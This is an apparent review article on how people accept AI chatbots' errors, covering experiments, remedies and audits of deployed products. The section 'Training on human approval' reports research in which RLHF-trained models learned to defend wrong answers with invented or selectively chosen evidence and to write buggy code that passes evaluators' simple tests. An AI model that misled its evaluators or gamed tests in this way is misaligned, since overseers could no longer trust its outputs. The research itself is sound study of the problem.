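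Still, answering was reasonable given what they believed. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while paid participants rated theirs at 37.7 and 73.5. Under this rule, someone who feels about 74% sure should answer. The AI had distorted their sense of what they knew, and a penalty for wrong answers does little to deter people who feel sure they are right.

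In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Without payment, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask. Search engines that put an AI summary above the results present answers in much the same way.

These experiments measure what people do when the AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right about the others.

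### Judging news alone after a month with AI

A single session can't show whether using AI makes people worse at catching errors later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and revised their judgments. Finally, they judged new items alone.

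The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items participants discussed with it. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

Some people have claimed more than this result supports. The study had no control group that did the same task for a month without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Participants may have tired of the study, or put less effort into the last part of each session once the novelty had worn off.

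The 15.3 points also refer only to judgments people made just after using the chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used it that day, fell by 6.8 points between weeks 0 and 4. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, which is compatible with no decline. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* compares week 4 with performance "before the study started", but the baseline was the judgments participants made after their first conversations with the chatbot.

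The finding that a fifth of participants became dependent on the chatbot is weaker still. Two coders read what the 67 participants wrote in weeks 0 and 4 about the chatbot and their own thinking, then sorted the participants into five groups. They labeled 14 people "Dependency Developers" based on changes in what those people wrote, not in their scores. The paper's example is P48, who recalled being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. The paper also uses P48, with the same quotations, as an example of the "Growing Skeptics", who supposedly became more critical of the AI.

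The study also can't show whether people accept wrong answers, because the researchers removed the 6 of 55 news items that the chatbot misjudged. At most, it suggests that people are less alert to fakes shortly after a tool has done the checking for them. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a control group.

### Do planted errors inflate the results?

Real chatbots are wrong much less often than the ones in these experiments. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the film answers were nearly always wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, even though they are meant to be hard.

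This matters a great deal for the total harm. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability q, and people react to its answers in the same way whatever q is, having it available beats working alone when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8, that is, when q > 0.36

If the chatbot's error rate were 12%, people using it would solve about 66% of the puzzles, 20 percentage points more than they would alone. They would still adopt most of the wrong answers they got when they asked it for help, but they would get far fewer of them.

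The objection is weaker when applied to the acceptance rate itself. Frequent errors might even make people more suspicious, so the experiments could understate how readily people accept a good chatbot's occasional errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by varying how often the AI was right. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

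In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in another they didn't. The table shows how often they adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The AI's record made a difference only when students received feedback. A worse record then made them more careful, but 61% still adopted the AI's answer after it had made four errors out of four, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance.

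A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a harder final test. The AI argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of students if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

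So frequent errors don't seem to explain the high acceptance rates. People should accept at least as large a share of errors from a chatbot that is usually right. Five conversations are a short history, though, and someone who uses the same chatbot for months has more chances to notice its errors. The AI in this study was also trying to persuade people, unlike a chatbot that invents a birthday. In another part of the third experiment, students saw only a one-line message stating a wrong answer, with no argument, and just 17% adopted it, so people who are already sure of the right answer can usually resist a bare assertion.

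### Tempting puzzles and small stakes

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the chatbot gave wrong answers that people already tend to think of, so it reinforced their intuitions. Most hallucinations, such as a wrong birthday for a stranger, don't match an existing intuition, which is a good reason not to apply the 80% figure to other kinds of question. Intuition doesn't explain the general pattern, though, because the film questions had no similarly intuitive wrong answers and the students in the third experiment started with the right answer.

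All these experiments used questions that most participants found difficult. People got about 28% of the film questions right without help, and the students in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments got 49% of the two-choice questions right, about the score expected from guessing. This difficulty limits how far the results apply to experts working in their own field, but it is fairly realistic for chatbot users, who often ask because they don't know the answer.

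The stakes were small, at 10 or 20 cents an answer plus a lottery entry. Payment had some effect in both sets of experiments that used it, so larger sums might have a larger effect. These results can't show how a nurse would treat an AI's answer about a drug dose.

Participants had few ways to check the AI's answers, which is perhaps the most important difference from ordinary use. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, and Jones and colleagues excluded students who admitted looking things up. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone did. The experiments therefore mostly measure how many errors people catch by thinking. People can test a price of 10 cents for the ball by thinking it through, but that doesn't help much with the colour of a turtle in a film they have never seen. They should catch more errors when they have a search engine and a reason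 to use it.

### When following the AI is sensible

Suppose a person is 70% sure of her answer to a two-choice question, and an AI gives the other answer. With no other information, she should switch if the AI is right on more than 70% of such questions. A person who is usually less reliable than the AI will therefore be right more often if she follows it, but she will also accept most of its errors.

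People can also become less accurate by rejecting AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected a right answer more than twice as often as a wrong one. Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right in only 63.9% of trials, 11 percentage points below what they would have achieved by always following the advice.

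The same reasoning weakens the case that Shaw and Nave's participants acted foolishly, and Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible. A chatbot that was right half the time did about as well on the puzzles as the average unpaid participant. Even participants given the reward and feedback, who did best alone, were nearly as accurate with the chatbot available (63.3%) as without it (64.2%).

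Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants received no feedback and didn't know this, and their experience with other chatbots may have given them good reason to expect right answers. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right.

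Some students switched to an AI's answer on the fifth question after seeing it get all four previous questions wrong, which they had no good reason to do. Some also abandoned answers they were 95% sure of. If that confidence was accurate, they should have switched only for an adviser that was right more than 95% of the time. But it may not have been accurate, given how poorly students had done on the original questions.

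An AI's usual reliability also can't explain why people are so poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the table below, the gap between how often people accept right and wrong answers would be zero for someone who accepted everything.

| Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
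| Shaw and Nave, third, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Shaw and Nave, third, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% | 35 points |
| Jones and colleagues, first conversation, AI disagrees | 84% | 57% | 27 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

The rates for Shaw and Nave cover only puzzles on which participants opened the chat, and those for *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* are calculated from its override rates. The tasks differ too much to rank the experiments. In every experiment, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, so they weren't following the AI blindly, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The gap between the two rates was largest when people had money at stake and learned after each puzzle whether they were right, which is faster feedback than chatbot users usually get.

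## Experiments: what makes people more or less likely to catch an error

Most of the experiments above kept the chatbot's style fixed and counted how many of its errors people accepted. Other researchers have varied the style, or added a warning or a link, to see whether people would accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. They judged answers largely by their explanations, looked for sources, and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. The researchers then tested these features on 308 people, who each answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta gave its answer alone,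 with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time when Theta was right | Time when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 min | 0.89 min |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 min | 1.05 min |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 min | 1.39 min |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 min | 1.44 min |

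Without explanations or sources, people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help. Theta's errors therefore tended to match people's own guesses. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. With sources, people took about 11 seconds longer when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

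It is less clear whether an answer with sources should also have an explanation. Without one, people caught more errors but also rejected more right answers. If Theta is right with probability q, the two versions lead to equally many right answers when

73.4q + 31.8(1 − q) = 79.9q + 23.1(1 − q), that is, when q = 0.57

When a chatbot's accuracy is above 57%, people do better with the explanation, even though they accept more errors. Most chatbots are probably well above that on everyday questions, so removing explanations would usually be a mistake unless errors are especially harmful.

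Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions occurred naturally, in only three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

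### Links that few people open

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they ignored the links, and 19.5% if there were none. So even those who opened a link usually ended up with the wrong answer. Part of their advantage may also reflect differences between people who chose to click and those who didn't.

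Theta's links were also better than many real ones, because they all led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suspect that broken or irrelevant links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this. An experiment by Li and Aral, cited in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), offers some support. In it, links and citations significantly increased people's trust in AI search results, even when the citations were wrong or invented. Trusting a result isn't the same as accepting its claims, but a person who doesn't open a link can't tell whether the page supports the claim.

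Møller and colleagues tested what happens when people do look at the evidence. They asked 917 people questions about short YouTube videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant about them. For some of those with an assistant, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third.

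| Compared with people who had no AI | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 3 to 7 points more accurate | 27 to 35 points more accurate |
| Deceptive assistant | 5 to 9 points less accurate | 29 to 32 points less accurate |

This is more encouraging than the cockpit studies, in which people followed a machine's advice despite contrary evidence on their instruments. But participants chose what to watch, and those who watched may have been more careful to begin with. In the deceptive round, people gave 45% of their answers without watching the relevant part even when the videos lasted less than a minute, and 60% when the videos were longer. Their average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

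Among people who skipped the relevant part of the video, the gain from a helpful assistant was about as large as the loss from a deceptive one. On these figures, someone who won't watch the video is better off with the assistant as long as it is right more than about half the time.

### Length and expressed doubt

The probability that a model assigns to its answer is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. Developers could show users this probability, but users normally see only the text, and its wording often hides that information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of it is lost. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right.

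The researchers compared people with the models in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference between the reader's confidence in an answer and the model's own. For example, if the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but a reader who sees only the explanation is 95% sure of it, the gap is 49 points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the reader's confidence and the model's separate right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate might improve a reader's calibration, but it wouldn't help them tell which answers to check.

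In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations and overestimated how often the answers were right. In the second, 179 people read versions written with low, medium or high confidence and at three different lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made readers more cautious and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

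This supports the idea that expressions of doubt work best within the answer itself. But wording can only convey the model's internal confidence, so a model that assigns a high probability to a popular misconception would still state it firmly. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so there would be fewer doubtful answers to flag in ordinary use. Most of the evidence concerns people's estimates of accuracy, not whether they used the answers.

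### A friendly tone

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) varied a chatbot's warmth. In the experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot, which gave the right answer to three. One version was neutral, and the other gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!"

The warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a wrong answer (a factor of 2.1). Someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's errors would accept about two thirds of the warm one's. The warm version raised the odds of accepting a right answer almost as much, by an estimated factor of 1.9, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers emphasize that only the effect on wrong answers was significant, but the similar estimates more naturally suggest that warmth makes people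 somewhat more agreeable in general. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. Participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, so the experiment tested only a small difference in warmth.

### Training on human approval

Developers may unintentionally train a model to be persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the people who rate the answers miss certain errors, this training may reward those errors along with good answers.

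The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Mistaken judgments |
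|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | +18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite containing errors.

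The three-minute limit matters because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. The programming result also depends on the choice of reward, which trained the model to pass simple tests. The researchers had no large set of human ratings for programs and had seen that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests of their own, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

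The percentages describe small models from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current products. Later evidence points in the same direction. *Machine Bullshit* found in 2025 that RLHF increased a model's indifference to truth, but its index of indifference describes the model's statements and doesn't measure how many errors evaluators miss.

### Who checks, and where they check

Participants in the warm-chatbot experiment could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 checked every question on ordinary websites and 63 checked none that way. People were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and its tone made no significant difference either. They checked more when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot.

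Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor, and users who trusted them were much less likely to open a website. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants already had before the study, but they measured it after the questions. Participants who had just caught several of the chatbot's errors might well have reported less trust as a result. The sample may also contain an unusually high share of people who check answers, because most people who started the study dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

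Opening more websites didn't predict higher accuracy, but the questions were unusually hard to look up. The researchers built them around facts on which websites disagree, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many pages credit elephants because a 2006 study of them became more famous. A search should usually help more with a court case or a shop's opening hours.

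Trusting users did ask questions, but they asked the chatbot itself. Even so, people in this experiment were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did, perhaps because it could search the web and correct itself.

People who notice a chatbot's error may still accept it if the chatbot defends it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to defend errors they had planted. Their 77 participants ranked equipment for survival on the moon, summarized an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. In the ranking task, the chatbot might claim that matches were crucial because oxygen was limited. Some participants paused and questioned the chatbot, asking, for example, "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepted the ranking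 anyway. One wrote that after a discussion of their disagreement, "it convinced me".

Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling and typing to see which habits were associated with overreliance. In the trip-planning task, people who overrelied heavily copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while others pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text. People who relied less also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer once and then ranked the items themselves, instead of returning to the answer for every item.

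Software could use such signs to decide when to suggest a check, but the evidence is still limited. Pasting a paragraph that contains planted errors puts those errors into the final text, so pasting is partly a form of overreliance rather than a separate sign of it. The pattern of hesitating and then giving in comes from only nine people. The researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

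### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

The most useful comparison of remedies comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was good about half the time. One group saw it unchanged, and each of the others saw it with one of three remedies:

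- a warning to verify the information, added to every answer;
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability;
- an argument for an answer that never stated the answer, so that people had to work it out.

The table gives the results for the logic questions. It counts only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Remedy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Extra time |
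|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | – |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | Little |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | Some |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | Most |

All three remedies reduced acceptance of wrong advice. The two other than the warning also reduced acceptance of right advice, but those drops were not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree 100 times and the AI is right in 90 of those cases. Without a remedy, the user rejects 34% of the 90 right answers, or about 31, and accepts 56% of the 10 wrong ones, or about 6. With highlighting, the user rejects about 43 right answers and accepts about 4 wrong ones. Before rounding, highlighting prevents 1.8 accepted errors and causes 12.6 more rejections of right answers, so it is worthwhile only if accepting an error is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a right answer (12.6/1.8).

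The same calculation for all the remedies, with both kinds of mistake weighted equally, gives the number of good decisions per 100 disagreements:

| Remedy | AI right in 50 of 100 | AI right in 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 64 |
| Warning | 64 | 70 |
| Highlighting | 57 | 53 |
| Hidden answer | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting and hidden answers helped in the experiment, where the AI was right about half the time. But highlighting would do harm if the AI were right more than 56% of the time, and hidden answers would do harm above 70%. A remedy that works in an experiment with many planted errors could therefore make people worse off with a current model. These thresholds assume that people would accept right and wrong advice at the same rates from a more reliable AI, which may not be true.

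Bo and colleagues use a different score, which divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. The warning raised it from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement. However, the score can be high even when people reject nearly all useful advice. Someone who accepted 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would score 2.0, better than any group in the experiment.

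The evidence for the warning is also limited. It comes from two logic questions, and with three remedies tested on two tasks, one result at p = 0.04 could easily be luck. The warning didn't significantly improve the score on the jar task. The researchers acknowledge that people may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, and a session of about ten minutes is too short to show whether they do.

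Hiding the answer had a larger effect on the jars, where people had to finish a calculation to learn the AI's estimate. If any movement towards the AI's number counts as acceptance, the share of bad advice that people accepted fell from 85% to 57%, but the share of good advice they accepted also fell, from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt. Many apparently ignored the estimate because working it out wasn't worth the effort, not because they judged it to be wrong.

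### Delay, a second AI and training

A forced delay is meant to give people time to think before they accept an answer. Bo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which waiting for AI advice changed how people used it. But in their own experiment, the remedies that took longest weren't the ones that most improved decisions, so extra time alone may not achieve much. Liu and colleagues add that measures that force people to think can also lead them to reject correct answers. A ten-second delay on each of 100 answers adds about 17 minutes, however many errors the answers contain.

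The warm-chatbot experiment gives no clear evidence that consulting a second AI helps people catch errors, though a second AI is fast and might make different errors from the first. People who consulted other AI tools more often got more questions right, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, which is where a benefit from the second AI should have appeared. People who are good at such tasks may simply be more likely to consult other AI tools, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to do so. Consulting other AI tools was linked to accepting the chatbot's answer more often when it was right, but had no significant link with acceptance or accuracy when it was wrong.

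The evidence on training has a similar problem. People who reported more familiarity with AI terms were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and, within the margin of error, no less accurate when it was right. Training that had this effect would help people reject false answers without making them reject more correct ones. But nobody in the study received training, and people who know more about AI may differ in many other ways.

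Kim, Vaughan and colleagues came closer to testing instruction in a small think-aloud study. After people had answered three questions, the researchers showed them prompts for examining an answer, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong, and had them try the same questions again. Participants asked for sources more often, but they changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

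## Audits, usage records and surveys of products in everyday use

In the experiments above, researchers planted the chatbot's errors or chose questions that it would get wrong. Auditors instead put questions to products that the public already uses and grade the answers. This gives more realistic error rates, but audits don't involve users, so they can't measure how many errors people would catch. To study that, researchers have examined records of what people do with AI answers and surveyed people about their habits.

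### Google's AI Overviews

Google places an AI Overview, a short answer from its Gemini models with links to web pages, above many of its search results. The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to run Google searches for the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

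Oumi explains the procedure on its blog. A program ran each search in a web browser, took a screenshot of the Overview, converted it to text and downloaded the passages the Overview cited. One language model compared the answer with SimpleQA's answer key. Another, Oumi's HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi left out Overviews whose cited passages it couldn't locate, so the percentages don't cover all 4,326 searches.

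Google disputes the results. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the study "has serious holes". Google objects that the answer key contains errors, that one AI graded another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches.

Errors in the answer key could matter more than Oumi allows. Google prefers its own fact-checked version of the test, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about 3 points of each other on the two versions. Three points is small next to a score of 91%, but it is a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi marked as not correct. If faulty reference answers accounted for all 3 points, the real figure would be about 6%. Errors in the key are unlikely to explain the improvement between the two rounds, because Oumi used the same key both times.

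The objection to AI grading is weaker for accuracy than for support. Comparing a short answer with a reference answer is easy for a language model, while deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes more judgment. Oumi checked HallOumi's judgments by hand for 25 accurate Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. But a grader that makes no mistakes in 25 independent judgments could still have a true error rate as high as 11%. Oumi reports no error rates for the model that graded accuracy, which it calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.

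Google's strongest objection is to the choice of questions. SimpleQA contains only questions that had made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o hallucinate, so they are harder than most of what people type into a search box, and the error rate for everyday searches is probably below 9%. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", but defended testing the product through its ordinary interface because researchers have no other access to it. Google could settle the matter with comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own, but as the data scientist David Bader told Ortiz, it hasn't published any.

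The same problem undermines the audit's most widely repeated number. The New York Times report, quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, put the total at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025) reported that more than one in ten searches produced an Overview in early 2025. At exactly one in ten, the total would be about 5 million an hour, or fewer if users' questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

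The share of correct answers that the cited passages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to check an answer. The table combines these figures with the accuracy scores.

| Overviews | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Not correct | 15% | 9% |

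An unsupported claim may still be true. A single unsupported detail is enough for an Overview to lose its "fully supported" grade, and Oumi found that the cited passages supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi also acknowledges that it doesn't know what text Google gives to Gemini, which may draw on other parts of the page or on unlisted sources. But a reader who opens a link to confirm an answer doesn't know this either. Between the two rounds, the answers became more likely to be right and harder to verify from their citations. Both changes make checking less worthwhile, so a sensible reader would check less.

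### News answers graded by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on an audit in which people graded AI assistants' answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

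271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had produced them. They rated each answer on its accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether it separated opinion from fact, and on whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that weren't in the broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

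The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the biggest cause, and a correct answer could fail on sourcing if it cited nothing, so 45% is not the share of false answers. The right-hand column below comes from the study's raw counts and leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
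|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall, but it had the fewest answers with significant factual errors. When misquotations are included, the four assistants have similar error rates, from 18% to 22%. Some quotations were entirely invented. When asked about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed words to the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere.

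Outdated answers were among the most common errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. All four assistants could search the web, so a cut-off date in the training data doesn't excuse these errors.

Across 3,113 questions, including some that broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17 times (0.5%). Most of the questions had well-documented answers, so refusing would rarely have been right. But the death toll of a recent earthquake in Myanmar was uncertain enough to call for a hedge, and 47% of the answers about it had significant issues other than sourcing. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini told two broadcasters that the astronauts hadn't been stuck and suggested that the user might be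 thinking of a film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time. In the BBC's own set of answers, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be chance. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, since the comparison rests on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The first round also used paid versions of three of the assistants, which would tend to hide some improvement, while the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants to answer correctly, and this would tend to exaggerate it.

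The graders' employers have a stake in the outcome, because public broadcasters fear losing audiences to AI assistants, and they used the study to call for regulation. The project teams reviewed every significant issue for evidence, which should have removed many unfair marks. A more basic limitation is that the journalists graded only AI answers, so nobody knows how often they would have found significant issues in answers written by a colleague or pieced together by a reader from a page of search results.

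The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In a smaller test in 2026, NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions with false premises from foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claim. The test favors chatbots, since search engines return pages that match a query and aren't built to dispute it. Still, someone who gives up a chatbot because it makes errors may switch to something worse.

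### Legal research tools and invented references

Some companies sell AI tools that base their answers on professional databases of cases and statutes, which should be more reliable than the open web. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Combining the two faults in a similar way would have raised Oumi's reported rate for Gemini 3 from 9% to about 60%. The legal tests date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current versions, but the results show that grounding answers in good documents doesn't eliminate errors.

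Invented references are easier to audit, because people can check whether a cited paper exists. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined more than 4,800 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its software flagged references it couldn't match to anything online, and people then checked them. The company reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers, roughly 1% of those examined.

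These references got past both the papers' authors and the conference's reviewers, so the count measures errors that people failed to catch, which most audits can't do. But nobody counted the invented references that authors removed before submitting, so the catch rate is unknown. The method also misses real papers cited for something they don't contain. And a garbled reference doesn't prove that a language model wrote it, since people also make mistakes when they copy titles and names.

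### Checking inside the conversation

Companies that run chatbots can see how users respond to answers within the chat. Anthropic (2026) used such records for its AI Fluency Index, which covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's own models, recorded which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. Anthropic considers these behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact, signs of skilled use.

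In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in those conversations but showed fewer signs of checking the output.

| Behaviour | Difference when there was an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Providing examples | +13.4 points |
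| Refining the work over several turns | +9.7 points |
| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |

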